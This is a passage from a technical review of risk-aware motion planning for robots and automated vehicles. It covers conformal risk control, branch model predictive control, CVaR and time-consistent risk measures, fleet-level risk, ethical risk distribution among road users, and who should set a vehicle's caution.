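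*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration to adjust a robot's movements. Its safety filter changes the robot's intended action as little as possible to satisfy a control barrier function, a rule that limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge of a safe region, here one metre from each person. The filter has to predict what people will do, so it adds a margin for prediction error. Conformal risk control sets the margin so that the average amount by which errors exceed it stays below a target. A small neural network then adjusts the margin from moment to moment.

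They ran 500 simulations with several pedestrians, whose behaviour came from a diffusion model trained on real crowds:

| Method | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function without a margin | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjustable margin | 3.0% | 84.8% |
| MPPI | 34.4% | 77.6% |

The adjustable margin prevented most collisions without the heavy loss of progress that the fixed margin caused. The formal guarantee covers only one time step, which lasts a tenth of a second. If the robot is in a safe state now, it will still be in one at the next step with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Over the 80 steps of the one-person test, a 1% chance of failure at each step would mean a 55% chance of at least one failure if the steps were independent.

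Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot missed its 99% target because the network's margins are imperfect, and that a change in people's behaviour would undermine the method. Another weakness is that they generated the calibration runs by simulating their own learned model of people, so the margin accounts for how unpredictable the simulated people are, but not for how far they differ from real ones. The real crowds in the training data also contained no robots.

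Adaptive conformal prediction updates the margin as errors occur. This keeps the average failure rate over time near its target, but failures may cluster in the most dangerous moments. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee that doesn't rely on averaging over time. They assume that behaviour varies with something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. A diffusion model generates calibration data for the current density, and a larger margin covers the remaining difference between generated and real behaviour.

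The size of that difference is again an assumption. If up to 5% of the probability might move to other outcomes, a margin must cover 95% of the calibration cases to be sure of covering 90% of the new ones. If up to 10% might move, the margin must cover every case that could arise in calibration, and a finite set of cases can't establish such a margin unless the errors have a known limit.

**Separate safety layers.** Leung and colleagues' controller, which overrides the traffic-weaving planner in dangerous positions, doesn't use the response model's probabilities. A layer like this can protect people even when the forecaster gives their actual behaviour zero probability. Ma and colleagues recommend keeping such a layer separate from the forecaster because better calibration can't recover a hazard that the model leaves out.

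The guarantee depends instead on limits on how people and vehicles can move, and on accurate sensors. If the limits allow for everything a driver could physically do, the layer will intervene constantly in dense traffic. Tighter limits let the robot move more freely, but they are another model of people, which can also be wrong.

Cheng and colleagues propose taking the limits from the rules of interaction that people already follow. One such rule might be that a driver may not pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. The planner would no longer need to estimate how likely that manoeuvre is, but its guarantee would cover only drivers who follow the rule.

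## How should risk be assessed when the robot keeps replanning?

Most of the planners described so far score a candidate plan as if the robot would carry out a fixed sequence of actions whatever people did. Because the robot keeps replanning, its behaviour is more flexible than any plan it scores, so the scores can overstate the risk.

### A plan that reacts

Suppose the car in the merge example has a third option, which is to edge forward and brake hard if the other driver does not yield. If the driver yields, the cost is 2, as before. If not, the car loses the gap, and the cost is 12 instead of 100.

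| Plan | Driver yields (97%) | Driver does not yield (3%) | Expected cost | CVaR, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 2 | 100 | 4.94 | 31.4 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Edge forward, brake if needed | 2 | 12 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

Both planners now choose to edge forward. They disagreed before partly because the best option was missing from the list.

A planner that compares only fixed sequences can't represent the option of edging forward and then continuing or braking depending on how the other driver responds. "Edge forward, then continue" ends in a collision 3% of the time, and "edge forward, then brake" gives up the gap even when the other driver has yielded. Reactive plans include those that take the same actions whatever the robot sees, so the best reactive plan never scores worse than the best fixed one, whether plans are scored by expected cost or a risk measure.

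The choice of aggregate can still matter. At a tail fraction below 7.5%, the CVaR of edging forward rises above 6 and the car waits. The plan also relies on the car noticing a refusal in time. If it notices too late in a share q of refusals, and then collides, the scores become

expected cost = 2.3 + 2.64q

CVaR at 10% = 5.0 + 26.4q

The CVaR car edges forward only if q is below about 3.8%. The risk-neutral car does so even if q is 100%, when edging forward is the same as going first. The two aggregates now differ in how reliably they require the car to recognise a refusal.

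### Planning with a tree

In *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control*, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) built a planner that searches directly for reactive plans. It represents the other driver by a few policies, which are simple rules such as "keep speed", "slow down" or "change lane". The planner simulates each policy for a few time steps, lets the driver switch to any policy, and simulates again, which produces a tree of possible human behaviour.

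The planner then finds a matching tree of robot trajectories, with one for each branch. After each split, the robot's branches must share their first state, because the robot can't respond to a choice before the driver has begun to show it. The planner chooses the robot's first action by considering everything the robot could do later.

The probability of each branch depends on the robot's planned movement:

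P(policy i) = exp(min(hᵢ, η)) / Σ exp(min(hⱼ, η))

Here hᵢ measures how safe policy i would be for the other driver, given what the robot plans to do in that branch. The cap η gives all comfortably safe policies similar probabilities. A driver is therefore unlikely to change lanes into a space the robot is about to occupy.

This gives the planner two ways to lower its expected cost. If a branch has probability w and cost J, a small change in the plan alters its contribution by about

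w × (change in J) + J × (change in w)

The first term rewards a plan that handles the branch better, and the second rewards one that makes a costly branch less likely.

Chen and colleagues tested their branch MPC planner on a simulated car that had to overtake another car and cut in front of it, while the other car might move into its lane. They used CVaR, with the tail fraction α controlling the trade-off between performance and robustness. At an α of 0.9, which is nearly risk-neutral, the car first nudged forward, which made the other driver less likely to change lanes. After 2.5 seconds the planner estimated that a lane change was very unlikely, and the car overtook. At an α of 0.1 the car stayed stuck behind, as it did with a planner that looked for one trajectory safe against every policy.

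The dual form of CVaR helps to explain the cautious car because it lets the planner multiply a branch's probability by up to 1/α. With α at 0.1, the costliest branch counts as certain if its probability is 10% or more, so nudging forward doesn't improve the score until it pushes that probability below 10%. With α at 0.9, the planner can raise a probability by only a ninth, and any reduction in the costliest branch's probability improves the score.

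In a merging test, the car prepared to pull in ahead if the other driver slowed down and to drop behind if the other driver kept the same speed. It eventually dropped behind. The merging tree split once, and the software took up to 80 milliseconds to solve it. The overtaking tree had three branches after the first split and nine after the second, and the software solved it within 100 milliseconds.

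The team also ran the planner on a four-legged robot that had to reach waypoints while a person steered a second walking robot nearby. The planner considered two policies for the second robot, walking on and stopping. At one point, the first robot planned to continue straight if the second stopped and to sidestep right if the second walked on. At another, it planned to cross in front of the second robot if that robot stopped and behind it otherwise. The optimisation was unstable at first because successive solutions could differ sharply, so the researchers had to add a penalty for departing from the previous solution.

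These tests demonstrate what the planner can do, but they include no collision rates. One reason for using CVaR was that it might help when the prediction model is wrong. The tests can't show whether it does, because the simulated driver chose its policies using the planner's own prediction model, either at random or by taking the most likely one.

### Influencing the other driver

In Chen and colleagues' model, once a driver has chosen a policy, that policy doesn't react to the robot. *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg, 2023) added drivers who adjust their speed to a car in front. In one simulated merge, a robot car at a standstill faced fast oncoming traffic. It waited when its planner modeled the other driver as keeping a constant speed, but pulled out when the planner modeled the driver as slowing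 down for a car ahead, within limits on braking.

The branch probabilities at a junction came from a behavioural model based on a simulator study of thirty experienced drivers, which related the decision to cross to how safely a driver could still cross or stop. When the probabilities were instead fixed at 50% each, the robot planned to slow down. With the behavioural model, it planned to speed up after about five seconds to signal that it would cross, which raised the predicted chance of the other driver stopping to 85.6%. In the remaining 14.4% of cases, the robot would have to manoeuvre more abruptly.

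This assertiveness depends on the planner using expected cost. If the same planner used CVaR at 10%, it would still treat the branch in which the driver crosses as certain, because that branch's 14.4% probability is above the tail fraction. The assertiveness depends even more on the behavioural model correctly predicting the effects of the robot's acceleration. Oliveira and colleagues did not test the plan on human drivers.

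Their simplest experiment isolates the benefit of reacting. A car approaches a traffic light that it can't see clearly until it reaches a certain point. One planner assumes that the light is red. Another optimises for green but keeps an emergency stop available. The third, branch MPC, gives each colour a probability of 50%. Over many simulated approaches, branch MPC had a lower average cost than the planner that assumed red, however often the light was actually red. It did about as well as the optimistic planner when red was rare and better when red was common, because it slowed a little in advance and avoided abrupt stops.

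### When the branch probabilities are wrong

*An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (Zhang, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) uses CVaR because predicted branch probabilities are often inaccurate. It treats planning as a game in which the planner chooses a tree of trajectories and an adversary shifts probability towards the highest-cost branches, as far as CVaR's ambiguity set allows.

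The test car turned left at a junction without traffic lights. Two other cars could each do one of two things, which gave four branches. Each branch had a probability of 25%, and with α at 0.6 the adversary can raise that to at most 41.7%. It therefore gives the two highest-cost branches 41.7% each, the third 16.7% and the lowest-cost branch nothing.

An earlier method, MARC, alternated between improving the plan and finding the worst probabilities, but it sometimes jumped back and forth between two extreme sets of probabilities. Zhang and colleagues added a term that pulls the probabilities towards equal values and weakens each round. From 500 starting positions in each of two traffic scenes, their method settled on a solution 100% and 99.8% of the time, compared with 90.6% and 95.2% for MARC. Their method averaged 26 and 53 milliseconds.

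Chen and colleagues' formulation also converged every time, but took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds. The difference in time is partly due to the solver. Zhang and colleagues ran the formulation on a general-purpose solver, while Chen and colleagues had simplified the problem at each step and used faster software.

The 500 runs measured computation, not safety. In a single closed-loop example, the risk-aware car drove more slowly than a risk-neutral one for the first three seconds, in case another driver did not yield, and then made up speed. It slowed more at an α of 0.1 than at 0.8. Because the other driver did yield, the example doesn't show what the slower driving would have prevented otherwise.

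### Deciding when to branch

Planning with a tree requires an assumption about when the robot will know what people are doing. *RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) studies this assumption in a contingency planner. The robot follows one shared plan up to a branching time, and that plan must be acceptable for every intention the other driver might have. After that, the robot has a separate plan for each intention.

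At each time step, RACP also updates its beliefs about the other driver's intention. It multiplies its belief in each intention by how probable the driver's observed position is under that intention, then rescales the beliefs to sum to 1. If two intentions start at 50% and an observation is three times as probable under the first, the beliefs become 75% and 25%. These beliefs weight the costs of the separate plans, so the objective is still an expected cost. RACP stays cautious by limiting risk, which it defines as the probability of a collision times its severity, to 0.05.

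The researchers compared it with other planners on an overtaking task, from 30 starting positions of the other car:

| Planner | Time to overtake | Average speed | Average smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACP | 3.84 s | 17.1 m/s | 0.61 m |
| RACP without belief updates | 4.46 s | 16.7 m/s | 0.84 m |
| Branch MPC with expected cost | 4.68 s | 15.3 m/s | 0.82 m |
| Most likely intention only | 3.71 s | 17.6 m/s | 0.48 m |
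| One plan safe for every intention | Never overtook | 14.9 m/s | 1.20 m |

Only the planner that considered the most likely intention had any collisions. (Its reported rate of 2.74% is less than one run in 30, so it must count something other than runs.)

Branch MPC and RACP both minimise an expected cost, yet Mustafa and colleagues say branch MPC was slower because its expected cost makes it overreact to unlikely branches. Without belief updates, RACP was only 0.22 seconds faster than branch MPC, so about three-quarters of its advantage came from updating its beliefs about the other driver. RACP also drove closer to the other car and used almost all of the permitted risk.

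In a second test, at a T-junction with two other cars, RACP travelled an average of 91.3 metres over 100 runs, compared with 83.2 for the planner that needed one plan safe for every intention. RACP could delay braking because its reactive plan included a backup. But its peak acceleration was higher, at 2.9 m/s² instead of 1.2, and its smallest gap averaged 1.58 metres instead of 2.08.

Branching earlier made the car faster but riskier, because its plans relied on everyone's intentions soon becoming clear. With branching times of up to 2 seconds, the planner sometimes found no plan within the risk limit and had to use the least risky one available. The exact branching time mattered less, since a version given the true time when the uncertainty would end travelled only 0.4 metres further than one with a fixed branching time of 2.4 seconds.

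With a fixed branching time, however, each round of replanning pushes back the moment when the planner assumes it will learn how the driver will respond. After one second of driving, that moment is still 2.4 seconds away. The belief updates limit the harm, but if the driver's behavior stays ambiguous, the robot can keep relying on information that it never receives.

Trees also grow quickly as drivers are added. With three policies per driver and two splits, one driver produces nine final branches and three drivers produce 729, because each split then has 27 combinations. Chen and colleagues left this problem for later work. RACP splits only once, and its computing time rose from 135 milliseconds with one other vehicle to 204 with three.

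### A limit that holds later but not now

When a plan depends on what happens along the way, the robot can assess its risk at several moments, and those assessments may conflict. Majumdar and Pavone want the assessments to be time consistent, which means that if two plans cost the same up to some later moment, and the first is no riskier than the second in every situation that could arise then, the first should be no riskier now.

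CVaR of the total cost does not have this property. Suppose a plan leads to one of two equally likely situations, each with three equally likely costs, and the robot uses a tail fraction of two-thirds:

| Moment of assessment | Possible costs | CVaR over the worst two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Later, first situation | 40, 0, 0 | (40 + 0) / 2 = 20 |
| Later, second situation | 30, 10, 10 | (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 |
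| Now | 40, 30, 10, 10, 0, 0 | (40 + 30 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 22.5 |

If the engineer has set a limit of 20 on CVaR, the plan is acceptable in both later situations but not now. The scores differ because the current one averages the worst two-thirds of all futures, which include only one outcome from the first situation and all three from the second. The later score averages the worst two outcomes of whichever situation the robot is in, and in the first situation one of those two outcomes has zero cost.

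The conflict affects choices as well as limits. The robot would now prefer a plan with a certain cost of 21 to this one, yet it would consider that plan worse in either later situation. Majumdar and Pavone describe a similar case with a limit of zero. They warn that such conflicts can also lead a robot to seek losses, or to judge a task feasible when it will turn out infeasible whatever happens.

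### Nesting one-step risk measures

The standard repair applies a risk measure one step at a time, starting from the end:

risk now = cost now + ρ(next cost + ρ(the cost after that + …))

Each ρ covers only the uncertainty that the next step will resolve, given the situation at that point. In the example, each later situation scores 20, so the plan has a risk of 20 now and meets the limit. Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) developed this approach for sequential decisions and derived equations that let a computer find the best decisions by working backwards. Majumdar and Pavone add that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent risk measure has this nested form. Chen and colleagues use the nested form in their tree.

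Nesting also settles the earlier case in which the other driver has a 90% chance of leaving at an exit before the merge. With α at 10%, the scores are:

| Plan | One CVaR, before the exit | One CVaR, after the driver stays | Nested CVaR, before the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go first if the driver stays | 4.94 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Wait if the driver stays | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The nested planner intends to wait from the beginning, so it has no choice to reverse when the driver stays.

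The nested planner is consistent in this way, but it is also much more cautious. Before the exit, the true chance of a collision from going first is 10% of 3%, or 0.3%. A single CVaR at 10% counts it as 3%, but the nested version counts it as 30%. Each level of nesting can multiply a probability by up to 1/α, so n levels can multiply it by up to (1/α)ⁿ, to a maximum of 1. With α at 10%, a chain of three events, each with a probability of 10%, counts as certain even though it happens once in a thousand times.

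An engineer could raise α to compensate. Keeping the total multiplication to a factor of ten would require an α of about 32% with two levels, 79% with ten and 95.5% with fifty. But then the planner would hardly react to a danger that arises within a single step. At an α of 95.5%, a 3% chance of a collision counts as 3.1%. How cautious the robot is thus depends on how finely the engineer divides time and how the danger unfolds, which have little to do with how much caution people want.

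Nested risk measures are also hard to interpret, as Majumdar and Pavone concede. A nested CVaR is a tail average of tail averages and, unlike a single CVaR, generally isn't the average over any fixed share of the worst futures. They still recommend nesting for sequential decisions, and leave open whether a measure could be both consistent and easy to interpret.

### Measures that nest without conflict

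Expected cost avoids the problem because the average of the averages is the overall average. In the two-situation example, the later scores are 13.3 and 16.7, and the score now is their average, 15. The worst case also avoids the problem because the largest of the later worst cases is the worst case overall.

Entropic risk nests as well. Let R be the entropic risk in a later situation. By definition,

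exp(θ × R) = E[exp(θ × C), given that situation]

The outer level averages exp(θ × R) over the situations, where R is the risk in each situation. This gives E[exp(θ × C)] over all futures, where C is the total cost. Taking the logarithm and dividing by θ gives the ordinary entropic risk of the total cost. With θ at 0.05, the two situations score 22.8 and 19.1, and the plan's current score is 21.0. The current score always lies between the lowest and highest later scores, so a limit that holds in every later situation also holds now.

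This works only if θ stays the same. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) studies a θ that varies with time and with what the decision-maker learns, and finds that entropic risk is time consistent when θ is constant. A robot that raised θ whenever it came near a school could therefore reverse its earlier plans. A discount factor has a similar effect, because it shrinks later costs and so makes the robot less cautious about them until they get closer.

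Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that there are no other such measures under certain conditions. They consider measures that are monotone and translation invariant and that give a positive risk to any cost that might occur and is never offset by a gain. If the score now depends only on the probability distribution of the total cost, and the measure is time consistent, it must be entropic risk, with expected cost and the worst case as its limits. (The theorem also permits a negative θ, which favours uncertain costs.)

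Adding positive homogeneity leaves only expected cost and the worst case. An engineer therefore can't apply all six of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms to the total cost, demand time consistency, and still choose a degree of caution between those extremes. Kupper and Schachermayer also show that without translation invariance, and under some technical conditions, the only measures left are those that rank options by expected utility. This connects time consistency to the independence axiom, which CVaR violates.

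In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove that two time periods are enough for the theorem, whereas the original proof used infinitely many. They also question the premise that a score should depend only on the distribution of the total cost, because such a score can't distinguish a danger that resolves early from one that stays uncertain until the end. If the score may also depend on when information arrives, nested measures such as nested CVaR become possible again.

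That relaxation is reasonable for a robot, since early information gives it time to brake. But a reactive plan already includes this benefit in its costs, because the robot brakes in the branches where it learns of the danger. Nested CVaR makes the score depend on timing even when the robot can't use the information. A 1% chance of a cost of 100 scores 10 if the uncertainty resolves in one step, but 100 if it resolves in two steps with a 10% chance at each.

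### Recomputing CVaR several times a second

A planner that computes one CVaR of the total cost, carries out the first action and then replans is exposed to these reversals. Suppose the car speeds up before the exit to prepare to go first, which adds 1 to the cost of waiting. If the driver then stays, the car waits at a cost of 7 instead of 6. If the driver leaves, the car has gained nothing by speeding up. The planner makes the opposite mistake with the two-situation plan, rejecting it at first although it would have accepted it later. None of the driving experiments above measured how often such reversals happen, so it is unclear how much they matter in practice.

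The tree used by Chen and colleagues avoids most of this. When the robot reaches a branch, the planner assesses it with the same nested rule it used in advance. The assessment can still change because the horizon has moved and now includes new events, but that happens with any aggregate, including expected cost. In Zhang and colleagues' planner, the uncertainty resolves at a single split, so a single CVaR and a nested CVaR give the same result within each tree.

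Frequent replanning can also make a planner less cautious when it draws few samples. With 16 fresh samples per round, a planner that uses CVaR at 10% to choose between going first and waiting draws no collisions 61% of the time, and then it goes. If it waits, it draws again in the next round, so even if nothing on the road changes, it has a 99% chance of deciding to go at least once in five rounds. If starting to accelerate commits the car to the gap, the car almost always takes the risk that its designers chose CVaR to avoid. Reusing the same samples from round to round, or requiring the same decision in several rounds before the car commits, would make this less likely.

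## How cautious should the robot be, and who decides?

Whichever risk measure an engineer uses, someone has to choose its tail fraction or θ, and a more cautious choice can raise the average cost. In the merge example, a car that uses CVaR at 10% always waits, at a cost of 6, while a risk-neutral car goes first, at an average cost of 4.94. One driver might gladly accept the higher cost to avoid a 3% chance of a collision, but it is harder to justify for a manufacturer, which makes the choice for millions of merges at once.

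### The long-run argument

The more independent merges a fleet makes, the closer its average cost comes to the expected cost. The chance that going first has a higher total cost than waiting is about 3% over 1,000 merges and less than one in a billion over 10,000. A fleet that always waits will almost certainly have a total cost about 21% higher than one that always goes first.

Even an operator who is risk-averse about the total cost may prefer that the cars go first. Over 1,000 merges, the total cost has a 10% CVaR of about 5,900 if the cars go first and 6,000 if they wait. The entropic risks of independent costs, however, add up. With θ at 0.01, going first has an entropic risk of 6,870 over 1,000 merges, and waiting is still better no matter how many merges the fleet makes.

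Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, makes the long-run argument with lives instead of costs. A self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003, but Thoma believes that many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. (A planner that minimised the CVaR of deaths would stay only if its tail fraction were below 0.2%.)

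Staying in lane looks unreasonable over 100,000 such choices. It kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average, with only about a 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths.

Thoma concludes that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the car acts for. It may be cautious if it acts for an individual driver, who will rarely face such a choice, but it should be risk-neutral in each choice if it acts for a designer or regulator, who settles all 100,000 together. Neither party is inconsistent, because they face different decisions.

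Thoma (2019) extended the argument to individuals in an earlier paper, *Risk aversion and the long run*. If rational people judge whole courses of action instead of single choices, Buchak's theory recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. Wilkinson (2021) replies in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that such arguments don't defeat theories that allow risk aversion. The dispute matters less for a fleet, because its designer makes all the choices at once.

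### Errors and accidents that come in clusters

The long-run argument assumes that the merges are independent, but cars in a fleet usually share a response model and therefore its errors. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model's 3% is right and a 10% chance that the true figure is 8%. Going first then has an expected cost of 5.43, so a risk-neutral operator still goes. But over a million merges, there is a 10% chance that going costs about 9.84 million, compared with 6 million for waiting. More merges don't reduce that chance. An operator who applied CVaR at 10% to the fleet's total cost would now wait.

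Monitoring can limit the damage from a wrong estimate. If the model put the chance of a collision at 3% and the true figure were 8%, the first 1,000 merges would produce about 80 collisions instead of 30, and the operator could change the software. An error about a rarer event takes much longer to find. If the model put the chance at one in a million and the truth were eight in a million, the fleet might have to make about a million merges before the operator could detect the error.

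The operator may also care whether accidents happen together. A software fault with a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of making 100 cars crash adds an average of 0.1 crashes a day, the same as unrelated mistakes that cause one crash every ten days. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that developers risk their reputations as well as legal liability, and 100 crashes in one day could ruin a company that would survive the same number spread over three years.

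This gives the operator a reason to apply a risk measure to the fleet's daily total, and perhaps to install new software on a few cars at a time, but not to make every car hesitate at every merge. Victims have no reason to share the operator's preference, since an injury is just as bad for them whether or not 99 other cars crashed that day.

### Averaging over people

Another objection to the long-run argument is that it adds up costs across people. The fleet's total cost falls because the small amounts of time saved by many passengers outweigh the injuries to a few people, but those savings don't compensate the injured. This differs from a gamble taken by one person, who stands to receive both the gains and the losses.

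A defender of expected cost can reply that if the risks and the savings fell evenly, each person could expect to gain from the policy, including those who later turned out to be unlucky. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A commuter who merges every day might benefit from such a system, but a pedestrian who never rides in the cars takes on some of the risk and saves no time.

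A more cautious aggregate still doesn't account for how risk is divided among people. Suppose one plan gives a cyclist a 2% chance of injury, while another gives the cyclist and the passenger a 1% chance each, never both together. If either injury costs 100, the two plans have the same cost distribution. Expected cost, CVaR and every other law-invariant measure depend only on that distribution, so they score the plans equally. A planner can distinguish the plans only if it tracks each person's risk separately.

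*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that motion-planning research generally treats risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle, and proposes a planner that can switch to the perspective of any other road user. If the cost function covers only the robot's own delay and damage, a smaller tail fraction may do little to protect anyone else. A lorry that hits a pedestrian at low speed may be barely damaged, so even a worst-case planner could treat the collision as minor.

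### A planner that shares out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that calculates a separate risk for every road user:

risk to a person = probability of a collision × harm to that person

Harm runs from 0 to 1. The planner estimates it from the speeds and masses of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person has a vehicle's protection. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the estimate to American crash records and deliberately left out age and gender. For each candidate plan, the planner takes the highest risk that each person faces at any moment, then combines these figures into one cost:

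risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average difference in risk + w₃ × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w₁ × responsibility discount

The average risk is an expected cost, averaged over outcomes and then over people. The average difference compares the risk for every pair of people, so it penalises plans that concentrate risk on a few. The greatest possible harm is based on the person who could fare worst, regardless of probability, as in worst-case planning. The discount gives less weight to people who create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. The planner adds the risk cost to costs for comfort and progress. It also has a maximum acceptable risk, which it exceeds only if it has no better option.

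The equality term can change a decision in ways that no measure of the total cost could. Suppose a passenger's risk is 0.01% and a cyclist's is 0.09% under plan A, while both have a risk of 0.06% under plan B. With equal weights, the first two terms add up to 0.13 percentage points for A and 0.06 for B. The planner therefore prefers B, a choice many people would consider fair even though B's total risk is 20% higher.

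But the planner would also choose a plan C that gave both people a risk of 0.09% over plan A. Plan C scores 0.09, which beats A's score, even though C puts the passenger at more risk and makes the cyclist no safer. Philosophers call this levelling down. With two people, an engineer can prevent it by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner gave other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, much lower risks than the selfish planner did. The car's own risk was similar under both, though the ethical planner shifted a small amount of risk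 from pedestrians and cyclists to the car.

The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The planner predicts each person's position with a normal distribution, the kind of model that Cheng and colleagues found badly wrong about rare behaviour. The other road users also followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility discount.

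The test used equal weights only as an example. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that society should set the weights and the maximum acceptable risk by consensus.

### Learning caution from human drivers

One way to find an acceptable level of caution is to infer it from what people do. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues had ten people use a joystick to follow an erratic car in a driving game. Every two seconds the lead car picked one of five actions at random, with a 2.5% chance of slowing down. Participants scored more for following closely but faced a large penalty for overtaking the lead car. Some backed off just before each new action and then closed the gap again, while others stayed close throughout.

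The method assumes each driver minimises a coherent risk measure and infers the ambiguity set that defines it. It starts with every possible distribution over the leader's five actions and uses each of the driver's choices to rule some out. For the most cautious driver, the remaining distributions put a high probability on the leader slowing down, while for a risk-neutral driver that probability was very low.

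After one minute of training data per person, the method predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten drivers. The error fell by about 30% in the best cases, but by less than 4% for two of the eight. For one driver the error doubled, because the method had ruled out almost nothing. If a driver starts out cautious and later becomes risk-neutral, the method still concludes that the driver is cautious. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) report in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* that their extended version has its clearest advantage where collisions are possible.

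A robot probably shouldn't copy the attitudes to risk that Majumdar and colleagues measured in their driving game. They didn't tell participants how likely the leading car was to make each move, so a driver who backed off may have been averse to risk, unsure of the odds or mistaken about them. Nobody could get hurt in the game, either. Even a perfect measurement of how drivers behave would leave out the attitudes of the pedestrians and cyclists who share the danger.

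A robot may also need to know how people feel about risk in order to predict what they will do. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, which made accelerating the better choice on average. A response model based on cumulative prospect theory predicted this better than one that assumed people usually maximise their expected reward.

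Kwon and colleagues had ten people build towers of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot expected people to maximise their average score, it often reached for the same cup as the person. When it used the prospect-theory model, the pair finished sooner and the arm moved less.

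The robot still maximised its own expected reward. Its designers had put the caution in the response model, as a description of the person, and not in how the robot aggregated the possible responses. Confusing the two could have unwelcome effects on the road. If a cautious driver has a 1% chance of refusing to yield and a bold one has an 8% chance, a risk-neutral car goes ahead of the cautious driver and waits for the bold one. An accurate model of human caution can therefore lead a robot to take advantage of cautious people. A car that used CVaR at 10% would wait for both drivers.

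### Letting users choose

A manufacturer could instead let each owner choose how cautious the car is. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that an AI system that acts as a person's representative should adopt that person's attitude to risk, but that the developer may fix the attitude of a system that serves as a tool. They also describe intermediate designs, such as a system that learns from its user within set limits, or one that offers a menu of ready-made settings.

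Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers should refuse some settings. No car should copy the risk attitude of a driver who regularly goes 30 mph over the speed limit or cuts across lanes. Limits on the tail fraction alone wouldn't be enough, because the effect of caution depends on which outcomes count as bad. In their example, a passenger is extremely risk-averse about being late. A car that adopted this attitude might speed, because speeding gives it the best chance of arriving on time.

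If the developer doesn't know a user's attitude to risk, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious one that is still reasonable. For example, a carpool driver needs the passengers' permission to drive with broken seat belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution deprives people of gains they would have wanted, and that treating losses as more important than missed gains already assumes risk aversion. Their objection is reasonable for a passenger who might prefer a faster trip, but weaker for a pedestrian, who gains nothing from the risk.

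Risk attitudes are also hard to measure precisely enough to set α. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that real behaviour is a better guide than hypothetical gambles, and that people's general descriptions of their own attitudes are more reliable than their rankings of lotteries. They suggest sorting users into broad groups on that basis. These groups could help a car choose between a cautious and a normal setting, but they would hardly help an engineer decide whether α should be 5% or 10%.

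The best argument for personal settings comes from Thoma, who says reasonable people disagree about risk and a company shouldn't impose one view on all of them. But this applies only to decisions that are the user's own, and a passenger has no special claim to decide how much danger a cyclist should face. Thoma also cites work by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who argue that if settings are personal, each owner may pick a selfish one even though all of them would prefer a world in which everyone picked a considerate one. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar pressure on Chicago's roads, where traffic sometimes moves 20 mph over the limit and careful drivers have to speed to keep up.

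A single setting for everyone has drawbacks too. Owners may live with the memory of a crash caused by a choice they would never have made, and companies or governments gain control over decisions that used to belong to individual drivers. Thoma also thinks it unfair to blame people for choices that make sense only from someone else's position. Designers can fairly object to being blamed for the total number of deaths if cautious settings chosen for users increase it, and a car's owner can fairly object to being blamed for a particular death that results from risk-neutral settings chosen for the whole fleet.

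### What vehicle rules require

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) adds that the systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must monitor and report the systems' on-road performance. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the global technical regulation takes effect through each country's own rule-making.

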